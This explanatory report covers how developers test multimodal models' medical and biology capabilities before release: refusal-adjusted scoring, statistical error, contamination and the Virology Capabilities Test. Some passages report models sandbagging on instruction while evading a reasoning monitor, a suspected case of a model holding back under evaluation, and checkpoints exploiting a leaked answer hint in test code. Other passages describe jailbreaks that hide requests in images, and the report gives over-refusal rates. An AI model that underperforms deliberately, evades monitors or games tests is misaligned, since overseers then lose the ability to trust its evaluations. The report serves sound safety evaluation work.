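# Pre-deployment assessment of medical and scientific capability gains in multimodal AI models

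## Multimodal models and the risks assessed before release

Pre-deployment assessment is the testing that an AI developer, often with outside help, does on a model before releasing it to the public. A multimodal model can process text along with other inputs, such as photographs, medical scans, video, or biological data like protein sequences. When such a model improves at medicine or laboratory science, the assessment has to establish how much it has improved and what harm could result. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

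An early example is OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, published in September 2023, when the company gave GPT-4 the ability to read images. OpenAI had asked medically trained red teamers (experts who deliberately look for a system's faults) to test the model on medical images, both as a layperson seeking advice and as a clinician. The model was inconsistent, sometimes reading a scan correctly and sometimes getting the same question wrong. It also had trouble with left and right. Scans conventionally show the patient as if facing the viewer, so the right side of the picture is the patient's left, and a model that misses this can place a tumor in the wrong lung. OpenAI did not consider the model "fit for performing any medical function".

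The model did little better in chemistry. It misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, though it occasionally recognized a poisonous mushroom. It also merged adjacent labels in a diagram, overlooked mathematical symbols, and stated some of its errors in an authoritative tone. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI carried over its assessment of the text-only GPT-4 because it judged that image input did not meaningfully change the model's abilities there. Models have since improved enough that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five different targets in laboratory tests.

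### How a model reads an image

Companies now market their leading models as multimodal or even "omni", and Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, distinguish five kinds of material that such a model might receive or return: text, images, audio, video and documents. Models are still weak at returning the kinds of material requested. When Patel, Hupkes and Strader gave five leading models 893 requests, many of which called for a picture, a recording or a file, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 34.9 out of 100 on whether it produced the right kinds of output at all. Medicine and laboratory work usually involve vision-language models, which take in images and text and return text.

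The language model inside a multimodal model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Images must be converted to the same form. *Multimodal AI in Healthcare* (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026) describes the common design as an encoder, a connector and a decoder. The encoder is a network that computes a vector for each small patch of the image. The connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In CXR-LLaVA, a model for chest X-rays, a linear connector multiplies each vector *z* of 1,024 numbers by a matrix *W*, learned in training, to produce a vector *h* = *Wz* of 4,096 numbers. The resulting "visual tokens" are placed in the prompt with the words of the question, and the decoder, which is the language model, generates the answer from the whole sequence.

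The vectors carry meaning because of how developers train the encoder. In a widely used method called CLIP, one network processes images and another processes text. Training pushes them to give similar vectors to a picture and its caption, and dissimilar vectors to mismatched pairs. An encoder trained on ordinary web images transfers badly to the clinic. Razzaq and colleagues explain that Microsoft Research therefore trained its BiomedCLIP on 15 million image-text pairs from scientific articles.

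In this design the language model never receives the picture, only the encoder's rendering of it. If a hairline fracture does not survive the encoding, no amount of medical knowledge further along will bring it back, and the language model can still compose a fluent report out of the wording of the question. (Developers seldom publish the designs of their leading commercial models, so for those the account is an informed guess.)

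### Error and misuse

Harm by error occurs when someone well-meaning acts on a model's wrong answer, such as a patient who ignores a lump because the model called the scan clear. Models can also contribute to harm by misuse, in which someone who intends to hurt others uses a correct answer, for instance by following sound laboratory advice to grow a dangerous virus.

In 2023, OpenAI sampled what early users were sending GPT-4V and found requests for diagnoses, treatment recommendations and advice on taking medication. Its red teamers also got the model to give instructions for making a dangerous synthetic opioid. The instructions contained mistakes, and OpenAI noted that such mistakes limited the model's use for that kind of task. Unreliability thus made the model dangerous for patients but also less useful to poisoners, so any general gain in reliability reduces the first risk and increases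 the second.

The conflict is clearest in troubleshooting, a skill that makes a model a good laboratory assistant and that its developer also tests for as a hazard. A model that can find the fault in a biologist's photograph of a failed cell culture may save weeks of work, and it would save someone preparing an attack just as much time. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, OpenAI hypothesizes that a main obstacle for a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down. In an earlier project, where GPT-5 proposed improvements to a laboratory procedure, OpenAI limited the work to a harmless experimental system under tight controls, explaining that advances in biological reasoning have implications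 for biosecurity.

The danger from a capability gain depends on which skill has improved. Better reading of chest X-rays helps patients and is of almost no use to an attacker, whereas better troubleshooting of virus cultures helps both. A single score for "medicine and science" would hide this difference.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee less harm from error, because people may respond to it by checking less. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in every 100 answers and its wary users catch 8 of them, so 2 go uncaught. A better model makes only 5 mistakes, but its users trust it more and catch only 2, so 3 go uncaught. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that users catch, the rate of uncaught errors is *e*(1 − *c*), which rises if *c* falls enough to outweigh the fall in *e*. These numbers are invented and the mechanism is a conjecture about behavior, but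 developers have reason to take it seriously.

Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for blind and low-vision people, ran a trial in which GPT-4V described photographs from users' phones. By September 2023, its 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. These users often cannot check an answer by looking. One tester recalled that the model "very confidently told me there was an item on a menu" when the item was not there. OpenAI reported that such errors became rarer and less severe during the trial, but Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. It also offered them a human volunteer who could verify an answer. The model's confident tone persisted after some errors had gone, but OpenAI gave no figures on whether people checked its answers less as the tool improved.

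Developers treat the misuse of biology differently from medical error. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a version of the company's formal rules for severe risks that tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The categories cover misuse of biology but not medical error. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, it tested answers to health questions but reported those scores separately, and no threshold under the framework depends on them.

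### The order of an assessment

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how an assessment runs from start to finish, at least for misuse, where the procedure is most formal. In practice the stages overlap, because developers test early versions while still training later ones.

Testers examine a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. A developer produces many checkpoints, and the one tested may differ from the one customers eventually use. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had access to several checkpoints of the OpenAI model and presented results for the one described to it as the representative launch candidate. Outside testers have little choice but to accept such a description.

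The developer also prepares a version with the safeguards removed, because an ordinary model declines many questions about dangerous biology and testers can't tell from a refusal whether it knows the answer. A "helpful-only" model, which SecureBio also calls "railfree", answers such questions. Testers who have only the ordinary model can count every refusal as a correct answer and treat the result as an upper bound. How refusals are handled can determine whether a model reaches a warning level. OpenAI set that level at 80% for one set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with refusals counted as correct. Removing refusals does not always raise a score. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and OpenAI used the higher figure.

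OpenAI then ran eight capability tests for biology and chemistry, four on laboratory troubleshooting and four on harder problems of biological prediction. It also drew on red teaming, outside testing and earlier studies of people working in laboratories. Images appear mainly in some of the questions taken from the Virology Capabilities Test. Testers try different prompts and tools to get the model's best performance, a practice known as elicitation. OpenAI acknowledges that the results are only a lower bound on what the model can do, since others might elicit better performance.

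A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. These results show that the model can sandbag when instructed, but not whether it does so unprompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the model's successor recognized it was being evaluated and held back. OpenAI's own tests of the successor showed little progress in biology, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Different groups use different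 tests, though, and that alone could explain much of the disagreement.

OpenAI compares each test score with an indicative threshold, a score that counts as evidence, but not proof, that the model has reached a given level of danger. These levels, called capability thresholds, are written descriptions of what a model would enable people to do. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. "Critical" means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without human intervention. GPT-6 Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four troubleshooting tests and on none of the four harder tests. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while conceding that two of the troubleshooting tests may have become too easy to be informative. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a High model must have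 sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

Once a model is rated High, assessment turns to whether its safeguards work. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model, while system-level safeguards include separate classifiers that scan conversations and block dangerous answers. Images complicate both, because a user can hide a forbidden request inside a picture, where a filter that reads only text will miss it. For GPT-4V, OpenAI turned known text attacks into screenshots to see whether they worked better that way. In other tests, it replaced words with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". OpenAI still runs tests that combine text and images in disallowed requests.

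Testers also have to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless to a biologist. SecureBio measured both kinds of failure in GPT-6 Astra. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests it should have refused therefore got some kind of substantive answer. OpenAI responds to such figures by arguing that a malicious novice would need tailored help repeatedly, over many steps, and that refusals, blocks and bans together create enough friction to prevent this. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a hypothesis about how attackers would work.

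OpenAI itself decides whether to release a model. Its staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, including details left out of the public version because they might help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group drew on that report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Through trusted access, vetted organizations can get biological help that is not available from the public model.

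OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model, so the public could not read the evidence until the decision had taken effect. On September 22, the company revised the model's scores on its health tests after finding that it had misconfigured the original runs.

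## How a gain over earlier models is measured

A gain is the difference between two models' scores, and it means little unless both models were given the same test under the same conditions. This is hard to arrange because models differ in how often they refuse and in what their training data contained. Before testing, someone has to decide that a change to a model is worth measuring.

### What prompts a new assessment

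Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release. It also assesses an updated model, or an old one offered in a new way, if it judges that the change could plausibly bring the model to a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards do not cover.

The earlier rules relied more on "effective compute", the amount of computation spent on training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's policy of the same year required them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to run them after every sixfold increase. A developer can calculate in advance when such a rule will call for new tests. But the rule can miss improvements that come from better tools or more time to reason, as well as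 changes in what a model refuses, which may need no training.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) as GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI added no training data and did no new fine-tuning. It changed only what the model would answer and who could use it, limiting access to organizations it approves. A compute trigger would not have required a new assessment, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the same eight biology tests that the company had run on Astra.

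An assessment can also report results for only some of a model's abilities. OpenAI trained the previous model in the series incrementally from GPT-5.5, and the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) omits results for abilities outside biology because OpenAI considered them comparable to GPT-5.5's.

Even a modest update may get its own system card, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) shows. That August, the company put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding and work products. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore referred to two models, and anyone using it as a baseline has to know which one they have.

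Sometimes a test result prompts a new judgment before a model is finished. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal testing. The release was still almost four weeks away.

### Elicitation and equal conditions

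Test results are lower bounds because elicitation is never exhaustive. Suppose that *S*(*e*) is a model's average score under a method of elicitation *e*, such as a particular prompt combined with particular tools. The model's ability is the largest value of *S*(*e*) over all possible methods. Testers have time for only a few methods, and the best of a few cannot beat the best of all. OpenAI names further fine-tuning and longer runs among the things that might have drawn more out of GPT-6 Astra. A model may also underperform deliberately, and testers may fail to notice. (A published number can still be too high, through luck or because the answers were in the training data. The lower bound concerns what elicitation missed.)

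The simplest way to raise a model's score is to let it do more work on each question. OpenAI ran the capability tests for its August update at maximum reasoning effort. Testers can also ask a question many times and keep the most common answer, as OpenAI did with 32 attempts at each of the 60 questions about tacit knowledge. This voting helps when the model tends toward the right answer. If a model gets a question right in 70% of independent attempts, the most common of 32 answers will be right about 99% of the time. But if the same wrong answer turns up in 70% of attempts, voting makes the mistake almost certain. OpenAI also used voting to set the human expert threshold for this test, which is the 80% score that the experts' most common answers achieved.

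Outside testers may know less than the developer about how to get the best performance from a model. OpenAI offered suggestions on elicitation for the testing described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

Testers should elicit as hard as they can when assessing how dangerous one model could be, but to measure how much it has improved, they must give the older model the same help. Otherwise they will mistake better elicitation for a better model. OpenAI failed to do this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which originally reported that Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of highly specialized knowledge, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. On October 30, Infobae reports, OpenAI lowered Astra's score to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models in the comparison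 had not. Astra had scored lower than its predecessor even with this advantage, and the correction widened the gap from 6.0 points to 8.4.

It is also unsafe to reuse a score from an old system card. OpenAI warns that results on its safety benchmarks are generally not comparable between system cards, because it changes the datasets and graders. Comparisons on HealthBench, a test of health advice, must also account for the length of the answers. Evaluators can address these problems by running the old model again under the new conditions, but this costs money and is possible only if the old version still exists.

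### Three ways of scoring refusals

Suppose a test has *n* questions, of which a model answers *c* correctly and refuses *r*. Testers can then calculate three different scores:

- Raw score = *c* / *n*
- Refusal-adjusted score = (*c* + *r*) / *n*
- Refusal-corrected score = *c* / (*n* − *r*)

The raw score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the refusal-adjusted score counts it as a right answer, and the refusal-corrected score excludes refused questions. If a model refuses some questions and gets at least one right and one wrong, the raw score is the lowest of the three and the refusal-adjusted score is the highest.

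OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% raw and 90.0% refusal-adjusted on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, which implies 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The model was therefore right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, or 86.4%. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% raw and 85.0% refusal-adjusted, which implies 47 correct answers and 4 refusals.

| Score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Apparent change |
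|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 38/60 = 63.3% | 47/60 = 78.3% | +15.0 points |
| Refusal-corrected | 38/44 = 86.4% | 47/56 = 83.9% | −2.4 points |
| Refusal-adjusted | 54/60 = 90.0% | 51/60 = 85.0% | −5.0 points |

These two models have the same weights, so they have learned the same things. Yet the raw score rose by 15 points from one to the other, while the refusal-adjusted score fell by 5. A reader who saw only the raw scores might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had taught the model a lot of biology in eight weeks.

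(Infobae also gives refusal rates of 29.2% for Astra and 9.4% for GPT-Rosalind-6, a little higher than 16 and 4 refusals in 60 would give. The likely reason is that OpenAI calculated these rates over all 32 attempts at each question, while the scores depend on the most common response.)

The comparison also gives a rough idea of how hard Astra's refused questions were. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 12 more questions than Astra and got 9 more right, which is 75% of the extra questions. If Astra refused those 12, they were somewhat harder than the rest, and the refusal-corrected score overstates a model's accuracy by leaving them out, though 12 questions are too few to be sure. The refusal-adjusted score is higher still because it counts all 16 of Astra's refused questions as correct. Random guessing among the four options would have got about 4 of them right, for a total score of 70%.

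Counting refusals as correct answers is a sensible precaution against missing a dangerous ability. On its raw score, GPT-Rosalind-6 would have fallen one question short of the 80% threshold. But the refusal-adjusted score is a poor measure of progress because a developer can raise it by training a model to refuse more, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of the tests for the High threshold, and attributes some very large jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training.

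SecureBio reports refusal-corrected scores, so its figures and OpenAI's can differ even when both groups use the same questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work, OpenAI gives Astra a raw score of 55.8% and a refusal-adjusted score of 63.1%, which correspond to a refusal-corrected score of about 60.2%. SecureBio measured 57.8% on a pre-release checkpoint with OpenAI's safety classifiers switched off. These four scores are all defensible, but they span more than seven percentage points.

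Refusals can also change after release. SecureBio has begun to repeat BioTIER, a test of 542 biology prompts at different levels of risk. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' results were flat between October 6 and November 5, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A change in refusals could also move a model's raw score on a biology test without any change in what the model knows.

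Testers who can get helpful-only versions of both models avoid most of these problems, since neither version refuses much.

### Statistical error

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test in SecureBio's evaluation, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The difference could reflect a real gain in capability or chance.

The 322 questions are a sample of all the questions that virologists might have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 60% and 322 questions, this gives √(0.6 × 0.4/322) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 55% to 65%.

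The difference between two scores includes the error in each. If each model had taken its own set of 322 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 2.7 = 3.9 points. Two equally good models would then differ by three points or more over 40% of the time, and SecureBio's result could not be distinguished from noise.

Both models answered the same questions, so testers can compare them question by question. This paired comparison removes much of the noise, because an unusually hard question is hard for both models. For each question, testers subtract the old model's result from the new one's. If *s* is the standard deviation of these differences and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the average gain is *s*/√*n*.

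A three-point gain on this test amounts to about 10 questions. In one hypothetical case, the new model gets 15 questions right that the old one missed, and misses 5 that the old one got right. The standard error of the gain is then 1.4 points. The gain of 3.1 points is more than twice that, so by the usual convention it is distinguishable from noise. In a second hypothetical case, the new model gets 55 questions right that the old one missed, and misses 45 that the old one got right. The net gain is still 10 questions, but the standard error is 3.1 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The models' overall percentages can't distinguish these cases, so testers would do well to publish how many questions changed in each direction.

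A model's score also varies between runs because the model chooses its words partly at random, so SecureBio runs the virology test at least ten times on each model and averages the results. For one pre-release checkpoint, it reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. The sampling error from using only 322 questions would be about 2.8 points at that score, so the 0.3 presumably covers only the variation between runs. More runs reduce that variation but not the sampling error.

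If GPT-6.2 Astra's average is about as stable as that checkpoint's, a three-point gain means the model almost certainly does better than its predecessor on these 322 questions, but it is less certain that it is better at troubleshooting virology in general. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same checkpoint but different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, so changing the safeguards can shift the score about as much as the new model did. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but it did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio called the changes mixed and saw no distinct step up in biological ability.

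Comparing across more releases strengthens the evidence of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group of organizations in June 2026, scored about 54% when SecureBio tested it without Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. A rise of seven points over two releases is less likely to be due to chance than a rise of three, although differences in the testing setup could explain part of the larger rise.

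Some tests measure a model less precisely than their number of questions suggests, because the questions are related. TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, has 156 questions, with three about each procedure. A model that misunderstands a procedure may miss all three. If results within a group of three have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + 2*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the standard error of Astra's 48.4% would rise from 4.0 points to 5.1.

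### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the training data, so that a model can succeed by recall. This is a particular problem for measuring gains because a newer model usually has a later training data cutoff. A test that was new to the old model may have been online for a year by the time developers collected data for its successor. The successor then appears to have improved when it has only seen the answers.

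OpenAI defends against this mainly with unpublished material. It wrote the tacit-knowledge questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never released them. For TroubleshootingBench, it asked scientists to write down procedures they had used themselves, and anyone who started from a published procedure had to change several steps. But because the material is secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are sound or the answer key is correct, and must rely on the developer's description.

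Recall can be hard to detect from a score, but a transcript may reveal it. In ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test built on known software flaws, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same kind of software and used that to complete the task. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's perfect score might be inflated.

A test can also give away its answers by accident. OpenAI gave models groups of five proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one in each group would. Some interim checkpoints worked this out from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts and decided to retire the test partly because of it.

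Evaluators can also revise a test to remove shortcuts and see whether scores fall. SecureBio did this with its virology test. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the revised version, and SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. The removed shortcuts therefore can't have contributed much to either model's score, but memorized facts could still have helped on both versions.

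### Saturation

A saturated test no longer separates better models from worse ones. The clearest example is ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so no later model can score higher.

A few ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key can put the highest achievable score well below 100%, and as models approach that ceiling, a real improvement adds only one or two correct answers. On a test of 60 questions, a model at 90% has only 6 left to gain, and the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, or more than 2 questions. OpenAI suspects that two tests, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, have become too easy, although Astra's raw score on TroubleshootingBench was only 48.4%.

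A test may also stop being useful for a decision while it still measures progress. OpenAI's indicative threshold on the virology test is 31%, an estimate of how well an expert at the 80th percentile would do. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, so new flagship models can be expected to pass. The test can still show whether one model troubleshoots better than another, because a score near 60% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

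When evaluators replace a saturated test, they can't measure a gain by subtracting a score on the old test from a score on the new one. They can address this by running both tests on the same model at least once. When OpenAI replaced two of its tests of biological design, it reported Astra's results on the old tests a final time alongside its results on the new ones.

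## Image-based tests of laboratory skill

Laboratory troubleshooting often begins with something a scientist can see, such as a missing band on a gel or unhealthy-looking cells. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can advise someone in that position. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025, and developers soon adopted it. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in documents about major releases or in their risk-management rules.

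### How virologists wrote the VCT

Each question describes an experiment in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives an account of how the questions came about. SecureBio looked for virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research behind them, and found some of them by talking to people at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. The average recruit had almost six years of experience. Between them, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. (Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, put the number of experts at 57, perhaps because some people's questions did not survive.)

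Other virologists then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, in which writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Next, people without the relevant expertise tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio removed any that they could solve. This left 322 questions, of which 221 (about 69%) include an image and the rest are text only.

The questions concern virology methods that someone could misuse and closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous to include. Researchers routinely use all the remaining methods for beneficial work. A high score therefore shows that a model gives good advice about practical virology. Any conclusion about weapons requires a further argument about how useful that advice would be to an attacker.

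### All-or-nothing scoring

A VCT question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out the true ones. OpenAI follows SecureBio's preferred scoring, which gives credit only if the model selects every true statement and no false one, so a model that misjudges one statement out of ten gets the same score as one that misjudges all ten.

Giving credit only when every statement is judged correctly makes guessing almost useless. Each of *k* statements can be true or false, so a model that guesses at random has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of getting the whole set right. The scoring also lowers the scores of test-takers who know a good deal. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it earns credit with probability *p*^*k*.

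| Statements | Possible answers | Chance of credit by guessing | Chance of credit if 90% accurate on each statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6.3% | 65.6% |
| 6 | 64 | 1.6% | 53.1% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.4% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 34.9% |

Whatever the mix of question lengths, pure guessing would score between 0.1% and 6.3% on average, compared with 25% on ordinary questions with four options and one right answer. (Partial knowledge helps a lot, though. A test-taker who is sure of all but two statements has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the rest.)

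All-or-nothing scoring also turns modest differences in judgment into large differences in score. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, a person's VCT score of 22% would correspond to judging about 78% of individual statements correctly, and a model's score of 61% to about 92%. The scores therefore do not measure the share of virology that a person or model gets right, and a score almost three times as high does not indicate three times as much knowledge. These figures are only illustrations, because errors within a question are unlikely to be independent.

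### Virologists against models

To find out how well people do, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them a selection of questions from those areas. None of them had written or reviewed the questions they received, and they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, 36 virologists took part and their mean score was 22.1%. (SecureBio's latest chart has the expert baseline at 21.6%.)

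Matching the questions to the experts is fairer to them, since a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another. Because the virologists therefore sat different tests, SecureBio compared each one's score with the model's score on the same questions. When the VCT came out, OpenAI's o3 was the leading model. It scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of them.

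Models passed the human level without their developers noticing. Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, in February 2024, 14 months before the test became public. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* credits the results with prompting xAI to add safeguards.

Scores have kept rising. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test, a result SecureBio had previously seen only from Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, near Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart. Comparison with virologists no longer distinguishes these models, because outperforming all of them is the highest possible result on that measure.

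Virologists do surprisingly badly on questions that other virologists wrote about everyday problems. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents the agreement of a few experts, which an individual expert is worse than expected at predicting. A virologist learns the methods of a few laboratories, while a model has been trained on papers, patents and online forums from a great many, so consulting it is a little like asking many colleagues at once.

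Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case a model would lose credit for answering correctly. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and began to wonder how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

Models might also pick the right statements without knowing the virology, for instance if false statements tended to be more sweeping than true ones. SecureBio's revised test, VCT-v2, is meant to resist such shortcuts, though the revision made almost no difference to either Astra model's score. The revised test also cannot correct for mistakes in the answer key unless new experts check the key as well.

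### How much of the score depends on images

OpenAI lists the VCT as a test of "multimodal troubleshooting", but 101 of its questions, almost a third, have no image. A model that got all of these right and every image question wrong would score 31.4%, just above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31%.

A real model is unlikely to have such a lopsided profile, and recent scores are too high to come from text-only questions alone. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions, so its score of 52.0% means about 167 correct answers. Even if it got every text-only question right, it must also have answered at least 66 image questions correctly, or 30% of them. The true figure is presumably much higher.

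A question that comes with an image can sometimes be answered without looking at it. The scenario may describe the experiment so fully that an expert could guess what the photograph shows. To find out how often this happens, testers would have to rerun the questions without the images.

Indirect evidence suggests that the images make the VCT harder. SecureBio has built two text-only tests designed like the VCT, one about molecular biology and one about selected human pathogens. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and 64.7% on them, compared with 52.0% on the VCT. The tests also cover different subjects, so the gap may have nothing to do with the images. Comparing the text and image questions within the VCT would provide better evidence, though these might also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

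### Two troubleshooting tests in text

OpenAI also tests troubleshooting with two sets of written questions that have no answer options. One set comes from ProtocolQA, a dataset by FutureHouse. Each question presents a commonly used published procedure with a gross error added, describes the poor result, and asks how to fix the procedure. The original questions were multiple choice, and in April 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott reported that o3 scored 78% on them, compared with an average of 79% for human experts. OpenAI removed the options from 108 of the questions to make them harder and more realistic, since a scientist with a failed experiment does not have a list of possible explanations to choose from.

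The other test, TroubleshootingBench, uses unpublished procedures from scientists' own work. The scientists, who had PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering, introduced the kinds of mistakes people make at the bench, such as mixing a sample badly, and described what happened as a result. Independent experts then reviewed the questions.

| | VCT | ProtocolQA, open-ended | TroubleshootingBench |
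|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 322, most with an image | 108, text only | 156, text only |
| Source | Problems from virologists' own work | Published procedures with gross errors | Unpublished procedures with subtle errors |
| Answer | All the true statements from a list | Short written answer | Short written answer |
| Experts tested | 36 | 19 | 12 |
| OpenAI's threshold | 31% | 54% | 36.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, raw | 55.8% | 41.4% | 48.4% |
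| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct | 63.1% | 45.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passes TroubleshootingBench and fails open-ended ProtocolQA. The opposite result would seem more likely, because ProtocolQA involves cruder errors in better-known procedures. Contamination would also help more on ProtocolQA, since its procedures are published and FutureHouse released its questions in 2024.

The human scores explain most of the difference in results. Astra's raw scores on the two tests are only 7 points apart, while the thresholds are almost 18 points apart. If OpenAI swapped the thresholds, Astra's raw scores would pass ProtocolQA and fail TroubleshootingBench. Each threshold is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, so it is higher when experts find the questions easier. Trained scientists can often spot a gross error in a procedure they know. They have more trouble finding a subtle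 mistake in another laboratory's private version of a procedure, where a model's broad exposure to the field may help more than a few years of work in one laboratory.

The expert groups are small, so the thresholds depend partly on chance. Among TroubleshootingBench's 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and a different dozen might have set the threshold several points higher or lower. The VCT's threshold has a similar weakness. OpenAI took it from a 78th-percentile score of 30.8%, and with 36 virologists, that score depends on how one or two people did on their own selections of questions. Astra's margin on the VCT is large enough that this doesn't matter, but its raw score on TroubleshootingBench is only 12 points above the threshold.

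Removing the answer options may also have made ProtocolQA harder in an unintended way. A failed experiment can have several plausible remedies, and test-takers can see from a list of options which one the question-writer had in mind. Without the list, a sensible answer may not match the expected one. This seems to affect people too, since they averaged 79% on the multiple-choice questions, while even an expert at the 80th percentile scored only 54% on the open-ended ones, though the comparison is rough because different people took the two versions. TroubleshootingBench avoids part of the problem because its questions were written for short answers from the start.

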